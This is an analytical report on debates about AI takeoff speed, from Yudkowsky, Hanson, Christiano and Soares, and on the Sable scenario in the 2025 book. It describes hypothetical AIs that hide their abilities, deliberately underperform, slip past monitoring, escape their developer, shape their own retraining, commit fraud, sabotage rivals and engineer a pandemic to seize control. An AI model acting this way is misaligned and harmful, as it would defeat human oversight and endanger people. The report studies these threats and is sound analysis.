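The animal comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. A human brain differs from a chimpanzee's in design as well as size, so comparing them can't show what would happen if somebody enlarged a mind without redesigning it. Yudkowsky himself wrote that the better design almost certainly accounts for most of the difference. He also joked that if separate brains were more efficient, evolution would have given humans four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other. A reader objected that the absence of four-headed apes proves little because evolution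 had no easy route to them, but allowed that two arguing halves of one brain would have been less far-fetched. Yudkowsky complained that people who believe in the wisdom of groups had never compared a hundred humans with one mind whose brain was fifty times human size. Nobody had made that comparison, so his own preference for the single large mind was equally untested. In the 2025 book, parallel scaling lets Sable become one larger mind of this kind.

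### Hanson's alternative: growth shared across an economy

Hanson's main objection was to the idea that one project would keep most of the growth for itself. He, too, expected growth to speed up sharply. He saw history as long periods of steady growth separated by a few abrupt changes to a faster rate, the latest being farming and industry. Going by those cases, he expected another change within about a century. It would take a few years at most, and afterwards the world economy would double every week to month instead of roughly every sixteen years. At one doubling a month, an economy grows about a million-fold in twenty months. He guessed that the cause would be computer copies of scanned human brains, which he called ems.

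To show why, Hanson told the story of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and keep repeating the process. His team carried out the plan, and in 1968 it demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Hanson thought that if any small group could pull ahead of the world by improving its own tools, it would have been this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community, as well as a few big ideas.

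He expected AI to develop in the same way. He distinguished an AI's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many smaller pieces of knowledge and skill that developers could add or exchange. If most progress comes from content, companies that use common standards will share or sell it and their AIs will improve together, while a company that starts from scratch on its own will fall behind. AI as a whole might then grow very quickly, but no single project could easily get far ahead of the rest.

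Yudkowsky replied that AIs couldn't share what they had learned so easily. Suppose two AIs both see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it. Even if they run the same program, their thoughts about apples are now in different languages. If they run different programs, sharing is much harder. AI developers at the time bought or borrowed data, but they hardly ever bought what another system had learned, because it was easier to let their own program learn from the raw examples again. An AI could apply an improvement to itself far more easily than it could sell it to others, so the gains, and the further gains they made possible, would stay with that AI. Hanson answered that academics and visionaries neglect compatibility, whereas commercial software companies work hard at it.

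Yudkowsky also argued that sharing among AIs wouldn't save people. Biological brains can't install upgrades, so humans would be like a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt any new technology. The AIs could agree among themselves to cut out such slow and unproductive partners. Hanson thought they would hesitate, because they would rely on property rights and contracts to keep the peace with each other, and taking everything from humans would threaten those institutions. If he was wrong about the institutions, a takeoff could still end badly for people even if no single AI pulled ahead.

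In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", a post of 3 December, Yudkowsky listed outcomes that his view ruled out, which makes the view testable. One was Hanson's shared economy. Another was an AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. He also ruled out an AI that does little to modify itself and that its programmers improve smoothly to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, and then somewhat further, without an explosion.

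He thought a more gradual rise was possible but less likely. Programmers with only partial insight might build an AI that is good at many tasks but can't do AI theory. They could then improve it fairly smoothly to the level of an average human, provided it already used huge amounts of hardware or would gain little from more. He said this outcome would count against him "to some degree".

### Returns on reinvested thinking

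Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the problem as an open research question. He asked how large the returns are when an AI uses its thinking to improve itself, and whether they stay large enough to sustain the process.

He began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 as a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

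Growth was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from fragments of the split atoms. The immediate neutrons alone gave a multiplication factor of 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so every increase had to wait for the late ones. Had the immediate neutrons alone reached 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, or twelve hundred times in the time Fermi's reactor took to double it once.

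The example separates the size of the return from the time each round takes, which the equations of 2008 did not do. Yudkowsky warned that he wasn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. He also mentioned a difference that favours the AI. Fermi controlled the pile with a neutron-absorbing rod, and the pile did nothing to push it out, but an AI would look for a way round an obstacle, for example by stealing computing power when it could not buy any.

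He then described three possible futures. In the "intelligence fizzle", tasks get harder so fast that the returns on thinking grow only as the logarithm of the amount of thought invested. An AI that invests 1,000 units of thought gains about 6.908. If it adds that gain to its investment, the next gain is about 6.915, and repeating the step changes almost nothing. In this future, life goes on much as before, and even AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries.

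The "intelligence combustion" is roughly Hanson's view, although Yudkowsky noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description. In this scenario, returns are slightly better than break-even, as they have been in the world economy for decades. AIs take over more and more of the world's mental work, and growth speeds up gradually until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Each AI contributes only a tiny part of the progress, and people have some chance to react.

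The "intelligence explosion" needs short rounds of self-improvement as well as returns well above break-even. In the early stories, the AI rewrites its software or acquires far more computing power on existing servers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time these quick gains run out, it is clever enough to take the protein route to nanotechnology. The short rounds explain the timescale of hours or weeks better than the keyhole does. The stories could run that fast because Yudkowsky assumed that existing code and computers allowed a very large gain in ability. If every round required a new factory or a long experiment, the same returns would produce a much slower takeoff.

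His evidence for high returns was largely human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. So each further gain in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more natural selection. Humans then achieved everything from farming to computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent of both, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than ours. He called his own summary of the fossil record "incredibly oversimplified". Even an accurate summary would describe the returns on natural selection, which works differently from an AI redesigning itself.

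He also drew on the growth of computing power and the progress of chess programs, but Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2008 that such records fit more than one explanation. Chips may have improved exponentially because each advance made the next one possible, which would suggest good returns on research. Or each advance may have become harder while companies spent exponentially more money to keep up the pace, which would suggest poor returns. Both explanations fit the same graph of chip speeds, so choosing between them requires knowing how much effort went into each generation of chips.

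Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had a formal model of smarter-than-human AIs designing still smarter ones, and that nobody knew how hard it is to improve a general AI by adding resources or changing its methods. Fermi had calculated in advance which layer of bricks would make the chain reaction in his pile self-sustaining, but Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to do a comparable calculation for AI, and he thought the date of an intelligence explosion was probably unknowable. As a next step, he proposed that each side write down its curve for the returns on thinking and say which historical observations would prove the rival curves wrong.

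## Neural networks and language models, 2017 to 2022: speed without self-rewriting

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI company, published its results for AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. After three days of training, it beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none (Goodhill, 2017). AlphaGo had beaten one of the best human players in the world only the year before.

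AlphaGo Zero starts with a neural network whose weights are random. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates which side will win. The program uses these estimates to look ahead through many continuations, and it usually chooses a better move than the network would alone. After the game, gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the network's estimates closer to the moves that lookahead favoured and to the actual result. The next game starts from a better network, which also improves the lookahead.

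This feedback loop is narrower than the one in the early stories. As the network gets better at Go, it produces better games to learn from, but it doesn't get better at designing learning programs. The training procedure that DeepMind's engineers wrote stays the same throughout.

### What Yudkowsky took from AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky was struck by how fast Go programs had improved. In two years they had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that human opponents hardly mattered. People had achieved this by improving and simplifying the design. His 2008 case had rested mostly on an AI that redesigns itself, but he now wrote that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". The famous three days cover only AlphaGo Zero's final training run. The two years of research are a better comparison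 with a takeoff, and they match the slower takeoff that he had said in 2008 would still support his argument.

He also thought the result counted against Hanson, who had expected most progress to come from accumulated knowledge and from parts that many companies would build and trade. AlphaGo Zero used none of the openings and tactics that Go players had worked out over centuries, yet it played better than the versions that had learned from human games. One laboratory had also pulled far ahead of everyone else. If others couldn't quickly copy the program, Yudkowsky wrote, the reason was either Google's special AI chips or DeepMind's skill at combining ideas that anyone could read about.

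Go is an unusually favourable case, however. A program that knows the rules can play itself millions of times and learn for certain who won each game, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, but pointed out that people, who also knew the rules, had needed centuries to master the game. If his opponents now believed that slow evidence from the real world would hold AI back, he wanted them to write down that assumption and watch for signs that it was wrong. Hanson replied that AI had often made rapid progress in narrow fields. He was asking whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, which success at a board game can't show.

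Yudkowsky had not predicted the result either. He admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, and concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. He may have been right about the direction of his error, but the result supports his theory less than it would have if he had forecast it.

### Warning signs that nobody agrees on

That same month, MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* announced another essay by Yudkowsky, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do about as wide a range of mental work as people can. The essay is about whether people would notice AGI coming.

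Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the figure fell to 10 per cent. Yudkowsky argued that people look to each other to see whether alarm is acceptable, and that a fire alarm works by letting everybody know that everybody else has heard it. Smoke under the door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm is, but people can argue about smoke, and he expected them to be able to argue about every sign of approaching AGI in the same way.

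Even the inventors of a technology can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was that programs would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on a common-sense test that requires working out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50 and 60 per cent, and within months a new method reached about 70.

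That result did not contradict the researcher's forecast. Yudkowsky picked the Wright and Fermi examples because the experts in them were wrong, so they show that an expert's "fifty years" can be badly mistaken, but not how often.

The essay changes what "no warning" means in his stories. In the 2008 version, people got no warning because a small project might stay secret. In 2017 he still gave a substantial probability to a secret project surprising the world, but he also described a possibility in which many alarming research papers are published in the final years and experts still disagree about what they mean. The second possibility is compatible with a gradual takeoff.

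### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

By then Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had replaced Hanson as the main opponent. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", he had argued that powerful AI would transform the economy before anyone built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay on 14 September 2021, and the two men then argued in an online chat.

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, against the 3 or 4 per cent that was normal at the time. His "slow" takeoff, which this report calls a gradual takeoff, would therefore be the fastest growth in history. He thought a slow takeoff more likely, but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky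 Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

He argues that people will probably build a slightly worse AI before an extremely capable one. The worse one would affect the world almost as much, so large effects will arrive before overwhelming ones. Competition supports this, because if a project could raise the money to build an AI that could take over the world, someone could have profited six months earlier by spending half as much on an AI that merely transformed it.

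He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If the final AI could go from human level to overwhelming power in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, and that AI would have reached overwhelming power first.

Christiano did expect strong feedback. He imagined a point when AI has doubled the productivity of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If the times keep halving, they add up to twelve months, so on paper his slow takeoff also ends in an explosion. But he rejected a jump from AI that hardly helps with research to AI that does it all in days.

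### Yudkowsky's replies: thresholds and late precursors

Yudkowsky accepted that weaker AI systems come before stronger ones. He denied that a system with 95 per cent of the technology must have nearly as much ability as the full version, or that one with nearly as much ability must have nearly as much effect. He pointed to the nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction, which existed only about an hour before the one that could. He also pointed to the Wright brothers, whose prototypes weren't just aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower than their first one.

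He used the reactor again to show how a small change in a feedback loop can matter. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, a thousand neutrons dwindle to almost none after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, they grow to about 22 million. Alexander found the comparison confusing when applied to AI, because nothing in an AI corresponds to the loss of neutrons. An AI that makes a discovery keeps it, so any AI that can keep improving itself is in some sense already past the threshold, and how quickly it then improves is a separate question.

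Other thresholds depend on the AI's circumstances. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing has a reason to behave well until it can hide everything, and then to act. A small gain in skill could therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour, and people watching the weaker AI might take its good behaviour as a success.

Yudkowsky also thought that many precursors would arrive too late to affect the economy. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay was bureaucratic. AI that could drive safely might exist years before regulators allowed it on the road. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". In that case, Christiano's four-year doubling would never happen, even if the technology improved steadily.

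Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which Yudkowsky had used as an argument in 2008. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could suddenly bring large gains in both. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, he argued, so they would find such easy improvements early. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case still proves that a modest change to a brain can open up many new fields at once. It does, but it is weak evidence about whether companies would find such a change late and all at once. Alexander, who leaned towards Christiano overall, concluded that the comparison deserved little weight.

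To show that his position was coherent, Yudkowsky sketched a takeoff:

- DeepMind uses an AI internally on a dozen experiments, where it helps to build smaller AIs.
- The next version works on its own design and produces a better builder of AIs.
- The staff get excited and give it ten times as many chips, while debating whether to warn anyone outside. They decide not to.
- The result is an AI with deep general intelligence, which works out that people exist and that it should hide its abilities from them.
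- It secretly designs a better AI, sets up a hidden copy elsewhere on the Internet, steals computing power and reaches superintelligence.

He insisted that this was just one example and that his view didn't depend on it, but it is a clear intermediate stage between the early stories and the book. The AI still redesigns itself, but it starts inside a large company and gets much of its early growth from chips its developers give it.

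### What the two could have tested

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World economy before a catastrophe | Very likely at least one year of 10 per cent growth | Growth probably stays on trend |
| Investment in AI | Probably trillions of dollars | Regulation probably prevents profits large enough to justify this |
| AI programming assistants | Worth under $10 million a year at first, then doubling yearly | Neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two would surprise him |
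| Last AI before the dangerous one | Can do practically the same things, less well | May be only hours or weeks older, and may have earned little |

The row on investment offered the clearest advance test. When Christiano described an industry that spent and earned trillions, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought the dangerous system was more likely to be an odd prototype at the edge of the field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane had been at the edge of the transport industry. Christiano thought AlphaGo had jumped ahead because individuals had written Go programs until a large laboratory took up the work, and that nobody could make a similar jump in an industry that had already spent so much.

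Most of the other differences were hard to test. As Alexander put it, Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly died, so their predictions looked identical until the end. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept describing past events as defeats for people who expected smooth progress, but would not say beforehand which events his own view predicted. Yudkowsky answered that he was confident mainly about what happens once an AI is well above human level, and much less about the turbulent period before that. His position is consistent, but it means he could not claim much support from AI's progress up to 2021.

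They eventually found one disagreement they could measure, over whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 per cent chance by the end of 2025, and Christiano at first gave it less than 4 per cent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a gold-medal score. The result supports Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI would improve at mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about a takeoff, because an AI could reach a gold medal through a jump or a series of small gains.

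### Smooth scores and uneven abilities in language models

Each side could cite GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as evidence. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the exchange, showed that the GPT models had roughly continued an existing trend in how well programs predict the next word of a text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have predicted from that trend which score would make a model useful. The models had gained abilities that the score didn't measure and that researchers discovered only afterwards.

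Alexander illustrated the point with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its makers publish a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The rate of improvement never changes, but anyone who judges the AI by its effects sees a sudden jump. So a smooth graph does not by itself rule out Yudkowsky's story, but it doesn't support a jump either unless there is some reason to think an important threshold lies just ahead.

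In September 2021 Yudkowsky said that AI from 2015 to 2020 had gone even further against Hanson's expectations than he had predicted, and called this "a case of me being wrong". He also wrote that year that neural networks had become capable and general much earlier than in the picture he defended in 2008.

He still thought GPT-3's generality was shallow. In his view, gradient descent had memorised a huge number of overlapping patterns, which together gave a "weird pseudo-intelligence" in any field with enough data. He expected a deeper kind of general intelligence, like the one that let brains evolved for chipping stone tools go on to build nuclear reactors. He thought language models might never lead to it, or someone might find it before the shallow kind had changed the economy much.

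### The sharp left turn

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) centres on a jump to that deeper intelligence. Soares expected that some team would eventually train an AI whose skills extended far beyond anything in its training. It would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. At the same time, the good behaviour its makers had trained into it would break down. He called this a "sharp left turn".

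He explained it with an imaginary company, OpenMind, that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs learn to pursue goals that people describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one AI begins to reason well about the world in general. Its training still leads it to form accurate beliefs but no longer makes it accept being shut down.

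Soares argues that the difference arises because accurate thinking leads to better results. An AI that learns to plan in one setting can use that skill in nearly all others, so many kinds of training push it towards the same general skill. Nothing comparable pushes it towards its makers' goals, because an AI can plan equally well for almost any goal. Better planning even works against some of its training. An AI that wants to achieve something can see that it won't succeed if people switch it off, so a habit of accepting shutdown becomes an obstacle.

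Soares illustrated this with human evolution, as he and Yudkowsky later did in the book. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, but kept enjoying food and invented condoms.

In a footnote, Soares wrote that he was not talking about recursive self-improvement. He said it could be one way for an AI to make the turn, but people have left every other animal far behind without being able to redesign their own brains. The post doesn't say whether the new skills appear over a weekend or during several months of training, but its argument requires them to arrive before the makers can notice and repair the failing alignment.

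This also changes why the AI ends up with bad goals. In the 2008 posts, a program accidentally altered its own goals while rewriting itself. In Soares's account, training never gave the AI the right goals, and the problem shows only once the AI is capable enough to act on the wrong ones.

Christiano makes the obvious objection that a larger organisation, perhaps a government, should have a slightly weaker AI first, which would prevent any single AI from taking control of the future. Soares replied that several natural trends, such as how high and how fast an animal can travel, changed sharply when humans arrived. He preferred not to argue the point further. He conceded that, inconveniently, sceptics of his view would probably see little to change their minds until it was too late. Good answers from an AI to moral questions wouldn't reassure him, because he expected those before the turn.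 He said that a better technical understanding of intelligence, or seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without such a turn, might reassure him, though he couldn't name the levels in advance.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment might extend further than ability does. The review traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise an AI while it learns, and ends up mostly pessimistic. Supervision matters for Soares's argument because evolution never checked or corrected what humans wanted, while an AI's developers can do both as long as the AI is weak enough to correct.

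### "AGI Ruin" and the return of the protein route

Soares's post develops a point from "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of reasons for expecting catastrophe. The list includes a short sketch of how an AI could kill everyone. The sketch starts with the route from the 2008 chapter on global risk, in which made-to-order proteins are the first step towards building nanomachines. The nanomachines copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread around the world, enter people's bodies and kill everyone at the same moment.

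In the 2008 chapter, the physical steps took about a week. The 2022 version gives no total time, and it also starts with an AI already far more capable than people, so it doesn't cover the takeoff. Yudkowsky offered it as a minimum, assuming that a smarter mind would find something better. Its ending is much more explicit than in 2008, when he wrote of an AI with the wrong goals gaining permanent control.

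The week in Yudkowsky's old chapter started when an AI learned to predict how proteins fold. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 became good enough at this to begin replacing laboratory methods, but nothing like the events he had described followed, because it was a specialised program with no plans of its own. The chapter had assumed that the AI would also be able to design new proteins and would have some reason to use them, and neither came with the ability to predict folding.

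### What remained of the early story by 2022

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky treated self-rewriting as one of several possible causes of the jump. He said that the AI that ends the world might be the first whose intelligence keeps growing as people add computing power, the first to find the real core of general intelligence, or the first to pass the point where self-improvement sustains itself. An AI could do either of the first two without changing its own design. His example of a project that could pull ahead had also changed, from one in a basement to a team of about fifteen people with access to a large company's chips.

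MIRI's leaders had also stopped hoping for the guarantee Yudkowsky wanted in 2008, that an AI's goals would survive a billion changes in a row. Soares called the search for provable safety "silly" and accepted Yudkowsky's standard of calling an AI safe if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing a billion people.

They still expected the jump, a single AI that gets ahead of everyone, and no warning that people would act on. But Yudkowsky no longer treated the first two as essential to the outcome. The day after the chat with Christiano, he considered a future in which dozens of companies approach AGI together through many small improvements, each knowing roughly where the others are heading. He thought this was less likely than a surprise from one side, but wrote that even then "everybody still dies".

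## The story in the 2025 book, step by step

In the book, human engineers produce the first large gain in AI ability. A company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, a new reasoning model with three features that earlier models lacked, and leaves it to work on mathematics overnight. By morning Sable has a plan to stop depending on Galvanic. Chapter 7 covers that night, chapter 8 the years when Sable gathers power, and chapter 9 what it does as a superintelligence.

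The events have no calendar dates, but the intervals between them are fairly clear. The timeline below follows SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. GPUs are the chips that do most of the calculation in AI.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| First night | Sable works for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs |
| Next morning | Galvanic trains Sable further on the night's results |
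| Days later | Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers; an independent copy starts running, and a smaller model, Sable-mini, later goes to the public |
| The next two months | Sable gathers money, helpers and influence |
| Three months after that | Rival AI projects become its main worry, and a pandemic follows |
| Six months into the pandemic | A tenth of humanity has died |
| A year later | The disease returns in spite of treatment, and robots begin to replace dead workers |
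| Another year later | The story turns to the reader, whose AI doctor has found cancer |
| Three years after Sable left the laboratory | Sable redesigns itself and becomes a superintelligence |
| About a week of experiments | It has the first tools for molecular nanotechnology |

If these intervals run back to back, 35 months pass between the release of Sable-mini and the reader's diagnosis. That leaves about a month for everything else before the three-year mark, which is tight but consistent.

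### Memory, parallel scaling and thinking in numbers

Sable has a more human-like long-term memory than an ordinary language model. In a comparison of the book with its own film, AI in Context quotes the description on page 117, "it can learn, and remember what it has learned". Sable can therefore use what it discovers in the first hour of the night during the second. The company that trains an ordinary model fixes its weights before release. That model can use whatever text is in front of it, including notes from earlier conversations, but working out a difficult proof doesn't make it a better mathematician the next day.

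Of Sable's features, parallel scaling matters most to the plot. Companies already run their models on many machines, mainly to serve many customers at once. They can also have a hundred copies try the same problem and choose the best answer, but those copies normally share their work only through text. Sable's machines think together as one mind, and Sable performs better the more machines it has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn", rather than 200,000 people talking.

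How much this helps depends on how steeply ability rises with the number of machines. If it rose in direct proportion, going from 2,000 GPUs to 200,000 would make Sable a hundred times as capable. In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the computing power would make an AI ten times as fast. If Sable followed that pattern, the hundredfold increase would make it only about three times as fast.

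Sable also does most of its reasoning in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and uses English only to talk to people. A typical reasoning model of 2025 calculates such a list at every step but has to reduce it to a word before going on. A word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. Sable's vectors contain 16,384 numbers, so at 16 bits per number, one vector takes up 262,144 bits. No network would use all that space efficiently, but Sable loses much less of its thinking between steps. People can't read the vectors, which is a disadvantage for Galvanic. In the story, AI companies accept this because a competitor would otherwise get ahead, and because other AIs can imperfectly translate a little of the reasoning into words.

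Galvanic combines all this in one model and trains it by a method nobody has used before, so nobody knows in advance what it will be able to do. *Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity* disputes this step, arguing that a company would first scale up a version of parallel scaling that worked only a little.

AI in Context left most of this out of its film, partly to keep the plot simple. The film's Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies, and adjusts its own weights. The film-makers wanted to suggest that stronger versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. The film can't establish that, because its writers decide whether the AI succeeds, but it does show that the plot works without the invented technique.

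### Sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs

Galvanic gives Sable sixteen hours to work on a large set of mathematical problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis. According to page 119, Sable thinks "over 1 trillion vectors total" at a hundred vectors a second. That total is right if each of the 200,000 GPUs produces a hundred vectors a second, since 100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds is 1.152 trillion.

Yudkowsky and Soares then count each vector as one English word and ask how long a person would need to think them all. At 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day, a person gets through 192,000 words daily. A trillion words would take about 5.2 million days, or 14,300 years, close to the book's "fourteen thousand years". The full 1.152 trillion would take about 16,400 years. If a vector holds more meaning than a word, as they think it might, the figure should be higher.

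But these years of thought happen in parallel. Suppose each GPU pursues its own chain of thought. In sixteen hours it produces 5.76 million vectors, as many as the person in the example would think in thirty days. The night is then more like 200,000 people with a shared memory thinking for a month than one person thinking for fourteen thousand years. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that extra researchers can't fully replace extra time, because ideas build on earlier ones. Sharing memories directly lets others use a result without anyone writing it up first, which should reduce this problem but can't remove it.

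According to SuperSummary, Sable uses about 13,000 parallel lines of thought for the mathematics it was assigned and the rest to learn and to improve its methods of thinking. If each GPU handles one line, the mathematics takes up only about 6.5 per cent of Sable's capacity. Nobody at Galvanic intended this. Earlier training on games and difficult problems had strengthened Sable's tendency to look for knowledge and use its resources well, and it now has far more resources.

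During the night, Sable improves much like a student learning how to study, gaining knowledge and better habits while its weights stay the same. It concludes that it could get more of what it wants without Galvanic's restrictions, and the company's monitoring doesn't detect this.

Sable also knows that Galvanic will apply gradient descent the next day to reinforce whatever thinking solved the problems. So it tries to solve a few of them in a way that will strengthen the thoughts it wants its future copies to have. On page 128, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it could prove the Riemann Hypothesis too, but that this "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". In the morning the engineers find several modest theorems, which look like ordinary progress, and are pleased.

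### Why Sable puts off improving itself

A few days later Galvanic releases Sable to large companies. These copies of Sable begin to recognise their shared plan and work together. One copy gets out of Galvanic's control and runs without supervision on about 2,000 GPUs.

That is a hundredth of the hardware Sable had overnight. At the same rate per GPU, the independent copy would need 67 days to think as many vectors as Sable thought in those sixteen hours. The independent copy directs the others, but much of Sable's thinking still takes place on its customers' machines. An AI in this position has a strong reason to make itself smarter. Sable tries, but on page 135 it decides to wait because it doesn't know how to improve itself while keeping its goals.

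Sable could try to improve by training itself further. Gradient descent could make it better at science or planning, but would change the same weights that hold its preferences. Training could protect those preferences only by measuring and rewarding them, and Sable can't specify them well enough for that. The resulting AI might remember everything Sable had done but have different goals, which would make it a rival to the present Sable.

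The other way would be for Sable to edit its design directly, making itself more capable without changing what it wants. To do this, it would have to know what the different patterns in its weights do, and early in the story it isn't intelligent enough to work that out. Sable therefore faces the same alignment problem as Galvanic, which failed to give Sable the goals it intended. Sable can't yet give its own goals to something smarter than itself.

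An example with invented numbers shows why waiting can be the better choice. Suppose Sable has a 30 per cent chance of taking control of the world without retraining, and a retrained version would have a 90 per cent chance. If retraining has only a 10 per cent chance of preserving Sable's goals, those goals have a 9 per cent chance of being achieved with retraining and a 30 per cent chance without it. Retraining becomes the better choice once the chance of preserving the goals exceeds one in three. It could also become the better choice if Sable's position became desperate, for example if a rival cut its chances without retraining to 5 per cent. The delay in the story therefore depends on Sable believing that it can win at its present level of intelligence.

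*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* applies the same reasoning more generally. It argues that explosive self-improvement is less likely than most accounts assume because, without a breakthrough in alignment, any person or machine that builds a more capable AI risks creating a powerful competitor. In the book, this caution only delays self-improvement, because Sable eventually finds the breakthrough.

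Until then Sable becomes more powerful in ways that don't threaten its goals. It can use more machines, remember more, and build AIs that are smarter than itself in one field but "lobotomized so as to follow orders" (p. 144).

Sable takes the same approach with Sable-mini. Companies often "distil" a successful model by training a smaller and cheaper one to imitate it. Sable makes sure that the smaller model Galvanic releases has "exactly the weights that Sable wants" (page 136). This is consistent with its failure to improve itself safely, because imitating a known mind in a weaker model is easier than making a stronger one that shares its goals, and an error in a weaker model would be less dangerous to Sable.

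### Money, helpers and rivals

The release of Sable-mini brings Sable into contact with the general public, which lets Sable keep a file on practically everyone and work out how to influence them.

For the next two months it quietly builds up its resources. It earns some money honestly through remote freelance work and gets some through fraud. It befriends lonely people, runs social media personalities through human stand-ins, and influences lobbyists. It encourages research on robots and has a person set some up in a remote barn. These operations are small by the standards of a state, but there are many of them, and few of the people involved know they are helping an AI.

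After three more months, Sable is worried mainly about other AI projects, because a rival developer could build something smarter while Sable holds back. It sabotages competing companies, but it can't reach some military laboratories that keep their computers off outside networks.

Sable can't get rid of people either. It still needs power stations, chip factories and repair crews, and it doesn't have enough robots to do the work. A disaster that destroyed industry would stop Sable as well. It aims to leave people too weak to resist or build a competitor while they keep maintaining its machines.

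### A disease that makes people depend on AI

Sable uses one of its specialised AIs to make a pathogen that causes several kinds of cancer. Existing drugs run short, and each patient needs an individual treatment. Sable-mini can design these treatments, so Sable can influence who survives.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the designer of this disease as a superintelligent AI that knows people will turn to it for a cure. That account captures the plan's purpose, but in the book, Sable has not yet reached superintelligence and still cannot redesign itself when it strikes this decisive blow.

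From here on, people do much of Sable's work for it. To save lives, they turn every GPU in the world over to Sable-mini, which at first needs an hour to analyse each patient. Within a week, human researchers have halved that time, so the same chips can treat twice as many people. They are also making Sable's own kind of mind run more efficiently.

A tenth of the world's population, more than 800 million people, dies within six months. AI researchers die in disproportionate numbers because many of them attended a conference in San Francisco as the disease began to spread. With so many workers gone, nobody resists automation anymore. A year later, cancers return despite treatment, factories make humanoid robots to fill the empty jobs, and people keep dying as more robots arrive.

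In this stage of the story, people hand control to Sable through a series of decisions. They accept a medical system because they need one, then robots because workers are missing. Each choice is reasonable given the emergency, and each leaves Sable less dependent on people. A real AI might not be able to arrange such a disaster. Collier, in a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, reports that the biologists she spoke to were extremely sceptical that this kind of bioengineering could work without long rounds of physical experiments.

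### Self-improvement after three years

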